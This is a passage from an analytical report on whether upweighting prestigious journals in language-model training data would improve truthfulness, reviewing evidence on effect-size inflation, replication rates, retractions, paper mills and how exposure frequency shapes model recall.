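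These studies make it hard to defend a general rule that prestigious journals inflate effect sizes more, or less, than other journals. Inflation rose clearly with journal rank in one field with very small studies, but weakly or not at all in the broader comparisons. In clinical medicine, the most prestigious journals publish large trials whose estimates hold up well. A single prestige exponent for all of science would give an early gene study and a large drug trial the same weight if their journals had equal scores.

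### What a model would absorb

The first reports that Dumas-Mallet and colleagues examined give an idea of what kinds of errors a model could pick up. Of 359 that claimed a significant effect:

- 159 had the right direction and were no more than twice the size of the meta-analysis estimate;
- 97 had the right direction but were more than twice as large;
- 103 had no support from the meta-analysis, which found no significant effect or, in six cases, a significant effect in the opposite direction.

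A model that learned all of these claims would get the direction right about 71% of the time, but more than a third of the effects with the right direction would be over twice their likely true size. The real exaggeration could be greater, because the meta-analyses miss unpublished negative results and so may be somewhat inflated too.

Prestige weighting could make an exaggerated figure more common in the training text. Suppose a prestigious journal publishes a small study that reports an effect of 0.50, and ordinary journals then publish four large studies that report 0.22. If the papers are equally long and the developer weights them equally, the small study makes up a fifth of the text on the subject. If the developer gives the prestigious journal four times the weight of the others, the small study makes up half, and the weighted average effect rises from 0.28 to 0.36. A language model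 doesn't simply average the numbers in its training text, so its answer could be closer to either figure.

Testing a model only on whether the treatment works would miss this error, because the correct answer is "yes" whether the effect is 0.50 or 0.20. But the size of the effect affects how many people a study needs. For 80% power, a researcher would need about 63 people per group to detect an effect of 0.50, but about 392 to detect one of 0.20. If the researcher relied on a model's inflated figure and recruited 63 per group, the study would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the true effect, and a significant result would overestimate it again.

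The original paper may contain the information needed to avoid this mistake. With 50 people per group, an estimate of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.89, which includes the true value of 0.20. A model that learned the interval along with the estimate could describe the effect's uncertainty truthfully. If the paper is behind a paywall and its abstract gives only the estimate, extra training passes over the abstract would repeat the inflated estimate without the interval.

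## Whether findings in prestigious journals replicate more often

Replications so far do not show that findings in prestigious journals hold up more often than findings elsewhere. The most direct comparison, from psychology, suggests they hold up less often, but it covers only 190 studies. Other large projects sampled almost only well-known journals, so their results show how reliable those journals are but not how they compare with others.

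### Replication rates and impact factor

*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) combined the results of eight earlier projects that had repeated studies from 27 journals, mostly in psychology. The researchers who ran the 190 replications judged 80 of them (42%) successful. Dougherty and Horne then estimated how the chance of success varied with the journal's impact factor, adjusting for each paper's citations, number of authors, year and area of psychology.

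In a logistic regression, which models yes-or-no outcomes, the chance of replicating fell as impact factor rose (slope −0.822). By this estimate, if a study in one journal has a 50% chance of replicating, a similar study in a journal with 2.7 times the impact factor has a chance of about 31%. The 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true value, runs from about 19% to 44%.

A second statistic, the Bayes factor, is much less decisive than this apparently clear evidence against prestigious journals. It measures how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The data were only 1.5 times as likely if impact factor matters as if it doesn't, and Dougherty and Horne treat any Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3 as uninformative. When they dropped citations and number of authors from the model, the Bayes factor was 1/2.31, which slightly favours no relationship,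 and impact factor explained only about 2% of the variation in outcomes.

The interval and the Bayes factor can disagree because the interval is calculated by assuming that some relationship exists, and it shows which slopes fit the data. The Bayes factor compares that assumption with a slope of zero. A hypothesis that allows a wide range of slopes scores lower for including slopes that fit the data badly.

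Only eight of the 190 studies appeared in journals with an impact factor above 10, the journals that prestige weighting would favour most. When Dougherty and Horne removed those eight, the slope became steeper (−1.227) and the Bayes factor rose to 6.6, which suggests that the eight had replicated better than the trend predicted. Eight studies are too few to show that the most famous journals are an exception, but their results make it unsafe to extend the downward trend to *Nature* or *Science*.

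The choice of studies to replicate could also have produced the trend. Dougherty and Horne point out that the replicated studies are not a representative sample. If replicators tended to pick doubtful findings from famous journals and ordinary findings from lesser-known ones, the slope would be negative even if all the journals were equally reliable. The analysis was also exploratory and used 2017 impact factors for all papers, regardless of when they were published.

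For 100 of the studies, researchers had rated how surprising each finding was. The more surprising findings replicated less often, and findings in journals with higher impact factors were slightly more surprising. These results do fit the previous section's explanation that journals which prefer surprising claims will publish more false ones. But the 100 studies came from only three journals, and the Bayes factor for surprisingness was again uninformative, at 1/1.58.

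### Reporting errors and strength of evidence

Replications are expensive, so Dougherty and Horne also looked at signs of quality that software can check in thousands of papers. A program called statcheck extracts each test statistic and its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on sample size) from an article and recalculates the p-value. Suppose an article reports t = 1.90 with 178 degrees of freedom as a significant result. The correct p-value is 0.059, so the result is not significant at the 0.05 level. Dougherty and Horne use the term "decision error" for a mistake like this, which changes whether a result counts as significant.

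An analysis of 667,208 tests from 45,144 articles published between 1985 and 2016 found that about one article in eight contained at least one decision error. Most of the errors made the results look better, with 8,515 turning a nonsignificant result into a significant one and 1,589 doing the opposite.

The error rate fell from about 4 per 100 tests in journals with the lowest impact factors to a little under 2 in those with the highest. Editors and reviewers at prestigious journals may catch more mistakes, or authors may check their work more carefully before submitting to them. However, most of the improvement came between impact factors of 0 and 2, and there was virtually no difference above 2. A developer who favoured a journal with an impact factor of 10 over one with an impact factor of 3 would gain almost nothing on this measure.

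Removing the lowest-ranked journals would lower the error rate only slightly. Suppose they supply a tenth of the tests and have 4 errors per 100 tests, while all other journals have 2. Removing them would lower the average from 2.2 to 2.

The evidence for significant results was slightly weaker in prestigious journals. For 299,316 such results, Dougherty and Horne calculated a Bayes factor comparing a real effect with no effect, then converted it to a probability that the effect was real, assuming even odds before the study. The estimated probability fell from about 0.90 in journals with the lowest impact factors to about 0.87 in those with the highest. With so many results, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but impact factor explained only about half a percent of the variation.

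The small deficit matters more if prestigious journals publish more surprising claims, because such claims need stronger evidence. Reaching a 90% probability takes a Bayes factor of 9 for a claim that starts at even odds, but 81 for a claim that starts with a one-in-ten chance of being true. Dougherty and Horne found no sign that high-impact journals require this extra evidence, and suspect that editors and reviewers at these journals accept weaker evidence when a claim is novel.

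Both checks have limits. Statcheck extracts results only from running text in psychology's standard format, so it misses results in tables, and it can't distinguish a test of a paper's main hypothesis from a minor test.

### Why selective journals may not select for reliability

Journals that reject most submissions do not end up with clearly more reliable papers. Part of the reason could be that reviewers often disagree about which papers are good. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment in which Peters and Ceci changed the authors' names on 12 articles that psychology journals had already accepted, then resubmitted them. Reviewers rejected most of them, citing serious methodological errors.

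They also describe a test at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two separate panels reviewed the same random sample of submissions. The organisers estimated that 60% of decisions came from an arbitrary process, compared with 0% for perfectly consistent panels and 78% for panels that accepted papers at random. By this estimate, the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

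Reviewers may still favour reliable work slightly, but if they also favour novelty, the two preferences could cancel out and leave prestigious journals about as reliable as other journals. That would be consistent with most of what Dougherty and Horne found.

### How psychology journals have changed

Much of this evidence is old, and psychologists have since changed how they work. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, extracted p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published from 2004 to 2024. Bogdan calls a significant p-value fragile if it falls between 0.01 and the usual threshold of 0.05. Even when studies have 80% power, about 26% of significant results should be fragile. A much larger share suggests low power, or researchers who tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

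The share of fragile results fell from 32% in 2004–2011 to just over 26% in 2024, and it fell in every branch of psychology. Larger samples probably explain part of the change. Bogdan reports in *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, an article for the Association for Psychological Science, that the typical social psychology study grew from 80–100 participants in 2004–2014 to about 250.

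Leading journals improved more than the others, going from publishing weaker results than less prestigious journals to publishing stronger ones. Over the whole period, the earlier and later patterns roughly cancel out, so there is no significant relationship between fragile results and SNIP, a citation score that adjusts for differences between fields. Bogdan notes that Dougherty and Horne's data come overwhelmingly from before 2017, which could explain their more pessimistic conclusion.

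The current advantage is small. A journal at the 95th percentile of the SNIP ranking has a share of fragile results about 2 percentage points lower than one at the 20th percentile. In a set of 103 replications that Bogdan cites, findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time and weaker ones 28%. If a similar difference applies here, 2 points fewer fragile results would raise a journal's replication rate by roughly 1 point.

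Low-ranked journals also vary more than high-ranked ones. They range from journals with mostly strong results to journals with mostly weak ones, while nearly all high-ranked journals are on the strong side. A developer who knew nothing else about a recent psychology paper could therefore use the journal's rank to avoid the worst cases. But Bogdan's sample leaves out predatory journals, where a filter might help most, and general journals such as *Science*, which prestige weighting would favour most.

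If a developer applied one bonus to leading psychology journals across all years, their weaker papers from the 2000s would get the same bonus as their stronger papers from the 2020s. Normalising scores by year wouldn't fix this, because it only corrects for changes in citation habits. The developer would need a separate exponent for each period, and evidence from that period to set it.

University prestige would be a worse guide than journal prestige. Researchers at top-ranked universities report weaker p-values, and the gap has not closed significantly since 2004. The share of fragile results is about 3.5 percentage points higher in articles from the top-ranked university than in articles from the university ranked 1,000th. Bogdan analysed the words in the articles and attributes about two-thirds of the relationship to subject matter. Leading universities do more studies of patients, hormones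 and brain activity, which are expensive to run with large samples. These topics may well be worth studying, but a developer who upweighted prestigious institutions would be choosing weaker statistical evidence on average. In the 100 rated studies that Dougherty and Horne examined, the prestige of the first author's institution did not predict replication.

### Replications across the social sciences

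Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, extended the evidence beyond psychology. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded the work to find out whether people and software can predict which claims are credible. The researchers drew a random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 well-known journals from 2009 to 2018. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication, and teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Reviewers approved each replication plan in advance. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect of the size originally reported.

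The findings replicated in 49.3% of the papers (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%), meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Most of the rest gave no significant result, but in 9.7% of papers the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

| Discipline | Papers tested | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 24 | 42.5% |
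| Business | 36 | 47.2% |
| Psychology and health | 58 | 49.0% |
| Sociology and criminology | 18 | 51.1% |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% |

Differences this large could easily arise by chance in samples of this size, so a developer shouldn't use the table to favour education over economics.

Effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original papers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so a typical relationship went from explaining about 6% of the variation to 1%. Some of this drop was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results, which overstate the true effect on average. But a model that learned the original figures would still exaggerate most of these relationships.

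Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 definitions of replication success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from combining the original data with the new data, which favors the original result. The lowest came from checking whether the original estimate lay within the replication's confidence interval. Which definition matters for a model's answers depends on what a user asks. Half of these papers would support a correct answer about whether an effect exists and in which direction, but fewer than a third would support a good answer about its size.

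A replication doesn't prove that the original claim is true or false. It can fail because the new study missed a real effect or because the setting or participants changed, and it can succeed because both studies share the same flaw. Tyner and colleagues conclude that the main problem is overconfidence in single findings, rather than failed replications themselves.

This evidence covers only well-known journals, such as the *American Economic Review* and *Psychological Science*, which is its main weakness as a test of the prestige proposal. Tyner and colleagues acknowledge that less prominent journals might have had a higher or lower replication rate. Prestige is a useful signal if findings in ordinary journals replicate 40% of the time, but weighting by it would do harm if they replicate 60% of the time.

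Comparing journals within the sample wouldn't settle whether prestigious ones replicate more often. Tyner and colleagues break their results down by discipline and year, but for individual journals they report only how many replications teams completed, not how many succeeded. The sample also has only about three papers per journal (164 papers from 54 journals). If the papers were split into a more prestigious half and a less prestigious half, the difference in replication rates would still have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

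Two earlier projects that Tyner and colleagues cite provide evidence on how often findings replicate, but not on whether the rate differs between journal tiers. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015, so their project included no lower-tier journals. Errington and colleagues (2021) repeated preclinical cancer experiments, the laboratory work that comes before trials in patients. According to Tyner and colleagues, the social science replications succeeded about half the time, with effects about half as large as the originals, and the cancer results were similar. Low replication rates are therefore not limited to psychology, and publication in a well-known journal does not guarantee that a finding will replicate.

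### Repeating the analysis instead of the study

Findings in leading journals look much more reliable when researchers reanalyse the original data instead of collecting new data. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reproduced more than 85% of published claims by rerunning the original analyses. When they varied the choices made in the analysis, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. The median effect was 99% as large as the published one.

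This is reassuring about calculation errors, but it is only weak evidence that the findings are true, because a fluke in the original data will still be there when someone analyses the same data again. Fewer than half of the economics papers in Tyner and colleagues' project replicated, which suggests that chance and selection cause more trouble than faulty arithmetic, although the two projects tested different papers. Brodeur and colleagues took all 110 of their articles from leading journals, so they couldn't compare tiers either. They found no correlation between robustness and the authors' characteristics.

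Different kinds of reliability are only loosely related. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, a companion to Tyner and colleagues' project, education had the highest estimated replication rate (63%) but the lowest rate of reproducing results from the original data (25%). In economics, the rates were 43% and 70%. Other possible signs of credibility were only weakly related to these measures, with a median correlation of 0.08. Even if prestigious journals did well on one kind of check, a developer couldn't assume that they do well on the others.

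### Fields without comparable evidence

Of the projects described here, only Dougherty and Horne's relates replication rates to journal rank, and it covers little beyond psychology. The replications in the other social sciences and in preclinical cancer research show roughly how often prominent findings replicate, but include no obscure findings for comparison. For medicine, the closest substitute is the evidence on inflated effects in the previous section.

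None of these projects tested findings in physics, chemistry, engineering, computer science or earth science. But papers in some of these fields make up much of arXiv, one of the two main scientific sources in Olmo 3's training mix. Replication is the wrong test for mathematics, where a theorem is true if its proof is correct. Tyner and colleagues also excluded qualitative research and papers that reported finding no effect, both of which will be in a model's training data.

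A developer who used one prestige exponent for all of science would be applying weak evidence from psychology to fields where nobody has tested whether findings in prestigious journals replicate more often. It would be safer to leave those fields unweighted until someone does.

### How much weighting could gain

Even without knowing the replication rate of each tier, we can work out how much prestige weighting could change the training data. In the worked example from earlier in the report, journals in the top tenth supply 10% of the scientific text. A weight of 4 raises their share to 30.8%. If every passage is equally likely to report a finding, then

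$$\text{change in the share of replicable findings} = (0.308 - 0.10) \times \text{gap} = 0.208 \times \text{gap}$$

where the gap is the top tier's replication rate minus the rate for all other journals. Training on the top tier alone would raise its share from 10% to 100%, so the multiplier would be 0.9.

| Gap between tiers (percentage points) | Change with a weight of 4 | Change with top tier only |
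|---|---|---|
| −20 | −4.2 | −18 |
| −5 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| +1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| +10 | +2.1 | +9 |
| +56 | +11.5 | +50 |

Dougherty and Horne's slope would imply a gap of roughly −20 if the top tier had 2.7 times the impact factor of the rest. A gap of +1 matches the rough estimate from Bogdan's recent data. The last row is an upper limit for a corpus in which half of all findings replicate. It assumes that every finding in the top tier replicates, so 44% of findings in the other journals do. Even then, giving the top tier a weight of 4 would raise the share of replicable findings only from 50% to 61.5%.

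A gap of +10 would favor prestigious journals and be larger than any in the evidence so far, but it would have little effect on the training data as a whole. In the example, 50 of every 1,000 passages are scientific, so an improvement of 2.1 points means that about one more passage in every 1,000 would report a replicable finding. With a gap of −5, about one fewer passage in every 2,000 would report a replicable finding.

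A higher weight would increase the possible gain and the possible loss equally. Training on the top tier alone would multiply both by more than four and discard nine-tenths of the scientific text. That risk would be reasonable only if there were good evidence that findings in prestigious journals replicate more often, and it is currently uncertain whether they replicate more or less often than others.

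Detecting a difference of 5 or 10 percentage points between journal tiers would take far more replications than anyone has yet run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between replication rates of 50% and 60%, researchers would need to test about 385 papers in each tier. For a gap between 50% and 55%, they would need about 1,560 in each tier, or more than 3,100 in total. Tyner and colleagues tested 164 papers with the help of hundreds of contributors.

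## Retractions and fabricated papers at both ends of the journal ranking

There are too few replications to compare journal tiers, but databases list tens of thousands of retractions. These at first seem to be strong evidence against prestigious journals.

### The retraction index

In 2011 the microbiology journal editors Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall calculated a "retraction index" for 17 journals. They divided each journal's retractions from 2001 to 2010 by the number of articles with abstracts it had published, then multiplied by 1,000. A journal that retracted 3 of 2,000 articles would score 1.5. The index rose with impact factor (p < 0.0001), which ranged from 2 to 53.5 across the journals (Retraction Watch, *Is it time for a Retraction Index?*, 2011).

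Brembs and colleagues fitted a straight line to these data and found that impact factor accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. They conceded that famous journals have more readers to spot errors. But they argued that more readers should also mean more citations, which are only weakly related to journal rank. They concluded that readership alone couldn't explain the retractions and that prestigious journals must also publish less reliable work. Brembs's later review, *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, repeats the comparison with figures of just under 0.8 for retractions and about 0.2 for citations.

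The two figures are not comparable because the first describes differences between 17 journals and the second describes differences between individual papers. Averaging over a whole journal removes nearly all the variation among its papers, which makes any relationship look stronger.

Suppose four journals of equal size have impact factors of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and retract 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 papers per 1,000. Across the four journals, impact factor accounts for 100% of the variation in retraction rates. Across individual papers, the share is the variance of the four rates divided by the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an average probability of 0.00125:

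$$R^2 = \frac{3.1 \times 10^{-7}}{0.00125 \times 0.99875} \approx 0.00025$$

In the same data, impact factor accounts for 0.025% of the variation in which papers are retracted. Grouping citations by journal would also raise the share of their variation that impact factor explains, to nearly 100%, because impact factor is an average of citations. The gap between 0.8 and 0.2 is therefore no reason to reject readership as the explanation.

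Fang and Casadevall thought that closer scrutiny of high-impact journals explained part of the link, according to Times Higher Education's *High-profile titles lead the field in number of retractions*. A journal's retraction rate is the share of its papers that are seriously flawed multiplied by the share of those papers that are retracted. If 1% of a famous journal's papers are seriously flawed and it retracts 30% of them, its rate is 3 per 1,000. If 5% of an obscure journal's papers are seriously flawed and it retracts 2% of them, its rate is 1 per 1,000. The obscure journal would then have a third of the famous journal's retraction rate, even though its papers are five times as likely to be seriously flawed.

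### Later counts

The correlation is much weaker in other sets of journals. In *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics*, Nagella and Madhugiri (2020) calculated the same index for 32 anaesthesia journals, 23 neurosurgery journals and 41 high-impact clinical journals. Its rank correlations with impact factor were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.22, none statistically significant. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, with an impact factor of 75, had retracted 0.6 papers per 1,000, about the same as a typical neurosurgery journal.

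There could still be a relationship. All three correlations are positive, and with about 30 journals a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.36 to be significant. In neurosurgery, impact factor predicted the retraction rate once Nagella and Madhugiri adjusted for the h-index and the number of papers, although that group had only 57 retractions.

A few people can also determine a journal's retraction rate. The *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* had one of the highest rates in the study, 17.4 per 1,000, but two fraudulent researchers wrote all 39 of its retracted papers. In *Retracted publications in medical journals*, Sebo found 878 retractions in 131 top-ranked journals from nine medical fields. Anaesthesiology accounted for 382 of them, and 47 of the journals had none.

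Publishers' policies also affect retraction rates. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted 46,087 retractions and found rates from 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. At the Association for Computing Machinery, 98% of the 354 retractions came from a single incident. The association describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high".

Raw counts are even less informative than rates. In *Comprehensive Analysis of Retracted Publications in Dentistry* (2020), Samuel, Cherian and Thomas report that 89% of retractions came from journals with impact factors below 4. If those journals also published 89% of dental papers, their retraction rate would be no higher than that of other journals.

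Retracted papers are also a very small share of the literature, so a developer who judged journals by their retractions would ignore about 99.9% of what they publish. The 2018 review by Brembs put the share at about 0.05%, and *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) gives 0.12% for nearly 42 million articles published from 2000 to 2024.

### Paper mills

The opposite problem comes from paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. Mills look for journals with weak review, and some bribe editors. The best-known case is Hindawi, whose parent company, Wiley, retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles and closed 19 journals over two years. Hindawi accounts for a quarter of the retractions in Oppenlaender's data. In April 2025 a single Sage journal retracted nearly 700 articles, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*.

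Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while retractions double only every 3.3 years and all publications every 15 years. Better detection could account for some of this growth. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 articles that readers had reported for sharing images with other articles.

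Many retracted papers appeared in journals near the middle of the ranking. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* examined 108 retracted studies and found a median journal impact factor of 3.1, with half of the studies in journals between 2.7 and 3.9. A developer who dropped only journals with negligible impact factors would have kept most of these studies.

Some fabricated papers reach top journals as well. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The classifier flagged 9.9% of 2.6 million cancer papers as resembling paper-mill products. The flagged share peaked at just over 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it reached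 11.7% in 2022.

On these figures, a paper in a top-tier journal was about a quarter less likely to look fabricated than the average paper. The true difference may be smaller. Scancar and colleagues took many of their genuine examples from *Cell* and three other prestigious journals, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the style of such journals. If 10% of cancer papers really came from paper mills, about 30% of the papers the classifier flagged would be genuine.

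The share of papers flagged varied far more between publishers than between tiers. The classifier flagged 67% of cancer papers from Verduci Editore and 38% from Spandidos Publications, compared with about 10% from Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley. But the last three publish so many papers that they account for over 40% of all those flagged, and excluding them would remove a large part of the literature.

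A fixed list of bad journals would soon be out of date. Richardson and colleagues followed a company that advertised guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals, 188 in all since 2018. Scopus, a citation database, later removed 33% of the indexed journals that the company listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. The company replaced a group of the removed journals with others. A journal score calculated from several years of citations could stay respectable for some time after a paper mill started publishing in the journal.

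### Duplicated images and the conduct of trials

Researchers can avoid the distortion of unequal scrutiny by inspecting papers from every tier of journal in the same way. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, did this for 20,621 papers in 40 journals, looking for images that appeared more than once but supposedly showed different experiments. Some cases were innocent mix-ups, while in others someone had rotated, shifted or altered the copy.

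Bik and colleagues found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of papers, and at least half of the cases had signs of deliberate manipulation. The problem was less common in journals with higher impact factors (p = 0.019). Two of the three researchers had previously found that these journals retract more. Both results can be true if prestigious journals publish fewer papers with this flaw but retract a larger share of the ones they do publish.

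The p-value corresponds to a correlation of about −0.37 across the 40 journals, so impact factor accounts for roughly 14% of the differences between them. Screening may matter more, since the lowest rate, 0.3%, was at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which had begun checking images in manuscripts before publication. The highest rate, 12.4%, was at the *International Journal of Oncology*.

A prestigious journal can still publish many such papers in a badly affected field. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) set out to review treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke, but became suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals and none worked in patients. Their paper, *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, reports problems in 243 of 608 articles (40%), nearly all involving images. Ten of the 243 were in *Stroke*, a leading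 journal in the field. Five of the six articles from *Cell Death and Disease* also had problems. By July 2025, journals had retracted 19 of the 243.

Clinical trials provide the best evidence in favour of prestigious journals. Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues (2021) used software to assess 176,620 randomised trials for weaknesses such as poor randomisation or inadequate blinding (patients or researchers could know who received which treatment). The risk of bias was consistently lower in journals with impact factors above 10, and more of their trials were registered in advance. The software agreed with human reviewers only about 63 to 80% of the time, depending on the type of weakness, and it could judge only what the articles reported. Still, the sample is far larger than those in the older studies of medical research standards that Brembs reviewed. Two of those studies found an advantage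 for higher-ranked journals and two did not.

On this evidence, a developer could reasonably give more weight to trials in high-impact medical journals, but not to laboratory research in high-impact journals. For laboratory research, the image studies suggest that higher-ranked journals have a smaller advantage, and a journal's own checks seem to matter more than its rank.

### Whether language models repeat retracted findings

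Fabricated papers matter for truthfulness only if models pick up their claims. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues tested this in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025). They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise discredited papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and it answered yes, or leaned towards yes, about two-thirds of the time.

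This result is now mainly of historical interest, since current models are much stronger and many can search the web for a retraction notice. We also can't tell from it where the model learned the claims. Thelwall and colleagues chose papers that had attracted a lot of online attention, so the model could have learned the claims from news stories and social media. In that case, removing the papers from its training data might have changed little. Some of the claims may also be true, because journals retract papers for reasons other than false results. In dentistry, the most common reason was plagiarism, at about 38% of retractions, and a plagiarised paper can repeat a correct finding.

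### Removing retracted papers

A developer can remove retracted papers without any journal score. The Retraction Watch database lists them and is free to download, and a program can match most of them to training documents by title or digital identifier.

Prestige weighting is a poor substitute for a retraction check. With the weight of 4 from the earlier example, a retracted paper in an ordinary journal would keep about three-quarters of its exposure, and one in a top journal would get three times its original exposure. In 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each published a COVID-19 paper that appears to have used fraudulent data. Nagella and Madhugiri recount that the World Health Organization temporarily halted part of a trial as a result. Prestige weighting without a retraction check would increase the exposure of both papers.

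Removing retracted papers is precise, but if 0.12% of papers are retracted, it would take out only about 60 million of the example's 50 billion scientific tokens. Retractions are also slow. In Sebo's data, the median delay between publication and retraction was four years, and a quarter of the papers took ten years or more. A model trained today would therefore include many papers that journals will retract later.

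Unmarked copies of retracted papers are another difficulty. Samuel and colleagues found unmarked versions of about a third of the retracted dental papers, and other researchers went on citing more than 60% of them after retraction. A web crawler could collect an unmarked copy, along with later papers that repeat its findings. Matching by title would catch many of the copies but not the later papers.

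### Cutting the bottom or boosting the top

Developers could go beyond retracted papers by excluding the journals where fabrication is most common. Whether this does more than boosting the top tier depends on how fabricated papers are spread across the ranking. If a developer removes the bottom tenth of the text and fills the space evenly with the rest, then

$$\text{fall in the fabricated share} = 0.1 \times (\text{bottom tenth's rate} - \text{rate elsewhere})$$

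Giving the top tenth a weight of 4 makes the multiplier 0.208, as in the previous section, and the gap is the rate elsewhere minus the top tenth's rate. Cutting the bottom therefore does more only if the gap for the bottom is more than twice the gap for the top tenth.

The table compares two hypothetical cases. In the first, 40% of papers in the bottom tenth are fabricated, compared with 10% in the middle and 8% at the top. In the second, which is closer to the cancer results, the rates are 16% in both the bottom tenth and the middle, and 12% at the top.

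| | Fabricated share, concentrated at the bottom | Fabricated share, spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| Weight of 4 for the top tenth | 11.7% | 14.8% |
| Bottom tenth removed | 9.8% | 15.6% |
| Both | 9.3% | 14.7% |

In the first case, removing the bottom tenth has almost three times the effect of boosting the top, and doing both adds only half a point over removal alone. In the second case, removing the bottom has no effect.

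Fabricated papers are concentrated in certain journals, but impact factor is a weak guide to which ones. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) covers 153,943 papers on RNA that doesn't code for proteins, a field popular with paper mills. The 20 journals with the most retractions published 14% of the papers but 57% of the retracted ones. Excluding those journals would cut the field's retraction rate from 1.9% to about 1.0%. This overstates the benefit of excluding journals, because the same retractions are used both to choose the journals and to measure the improvement. Choosing journals by their retractions would also miss those that rarely retract papers. Journals from the publisher MDPI had four retracted papers in this field and 113 that readers had publicly questioned.

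The case for cutting journals from the training data is stronger than the case for boosting prestigious ones, if the developer chooses which journals to cut by their record of fabricated papers. A low citation score alone is a bad reason to exclude a journal. Cutting every journal with a score of zero would remove more than a quarter of the abstracts in Laï-king and Paroubek's data, including a great deal of honest work and probably some failed replications of famous findings.

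## How repeated text becomes a model's factual claims

Training a model on a finding more often strengthens its recall of that finding, whether the finding is true or false.

### From a sentence to an assertion

Suppose a training document says that drug X improves memory. When the model reaches the words "Drug X", it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only two continuations are plausible, "improves memory" and "does not affect memory", and the model gives the first a probability p of 0.2. The training program then takes three steps:

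1. It calculates the prediction error, −ln p, which is 1.61 here and would be 0 if p were 1.
2. It works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error.
3. It moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which raises p.

Each exposure pushes up the model's internal score for "improves memory" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that phrase. This factor is 0.8 when p is 0.2 and 0.1 when p is 0.9, so further exposures matter less as p rises.

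Because a model uses many of the same parameters for related sentences, training on one sentence about drug X can also change its answer to "Does drug X help memory?" This transfer is unreliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained models on statements that a made-up name stood for a famous person. The models could often use the made-up name to identify the person if it came first in the statement, but they did very poorly if the famous name came first. Many copies of one abstract may therefore teach a model less than several papers that state the same finding in different ways.

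### How recall depends on exposure

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) provide the best-known early evidence in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

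People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't miss these questions because they are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on the rare ones, most of which the model had already got wrong.

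These results suggest that modest upweighting has a small effect. BLOOM gained about 30 percentage points from a thousandfold increase in documents, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, tripling the exposures would add about 5 points. The gain may be smaller if the added exposures are copies of one paper rather than different documents.

More recent models still seem to be most accurate about much-discussed work. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, for references in four fields. Every model invented a larger share of its references when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The real papers they named were mostly famous, with median citation counts from 359 to 1,133, depending on the model. Some of the gap may arise because recent papers appeared after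 a model's training ended. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, also treats the loss and distortion of such facts as a continuing problem that standard tests can hide.

#### Exposures and passes

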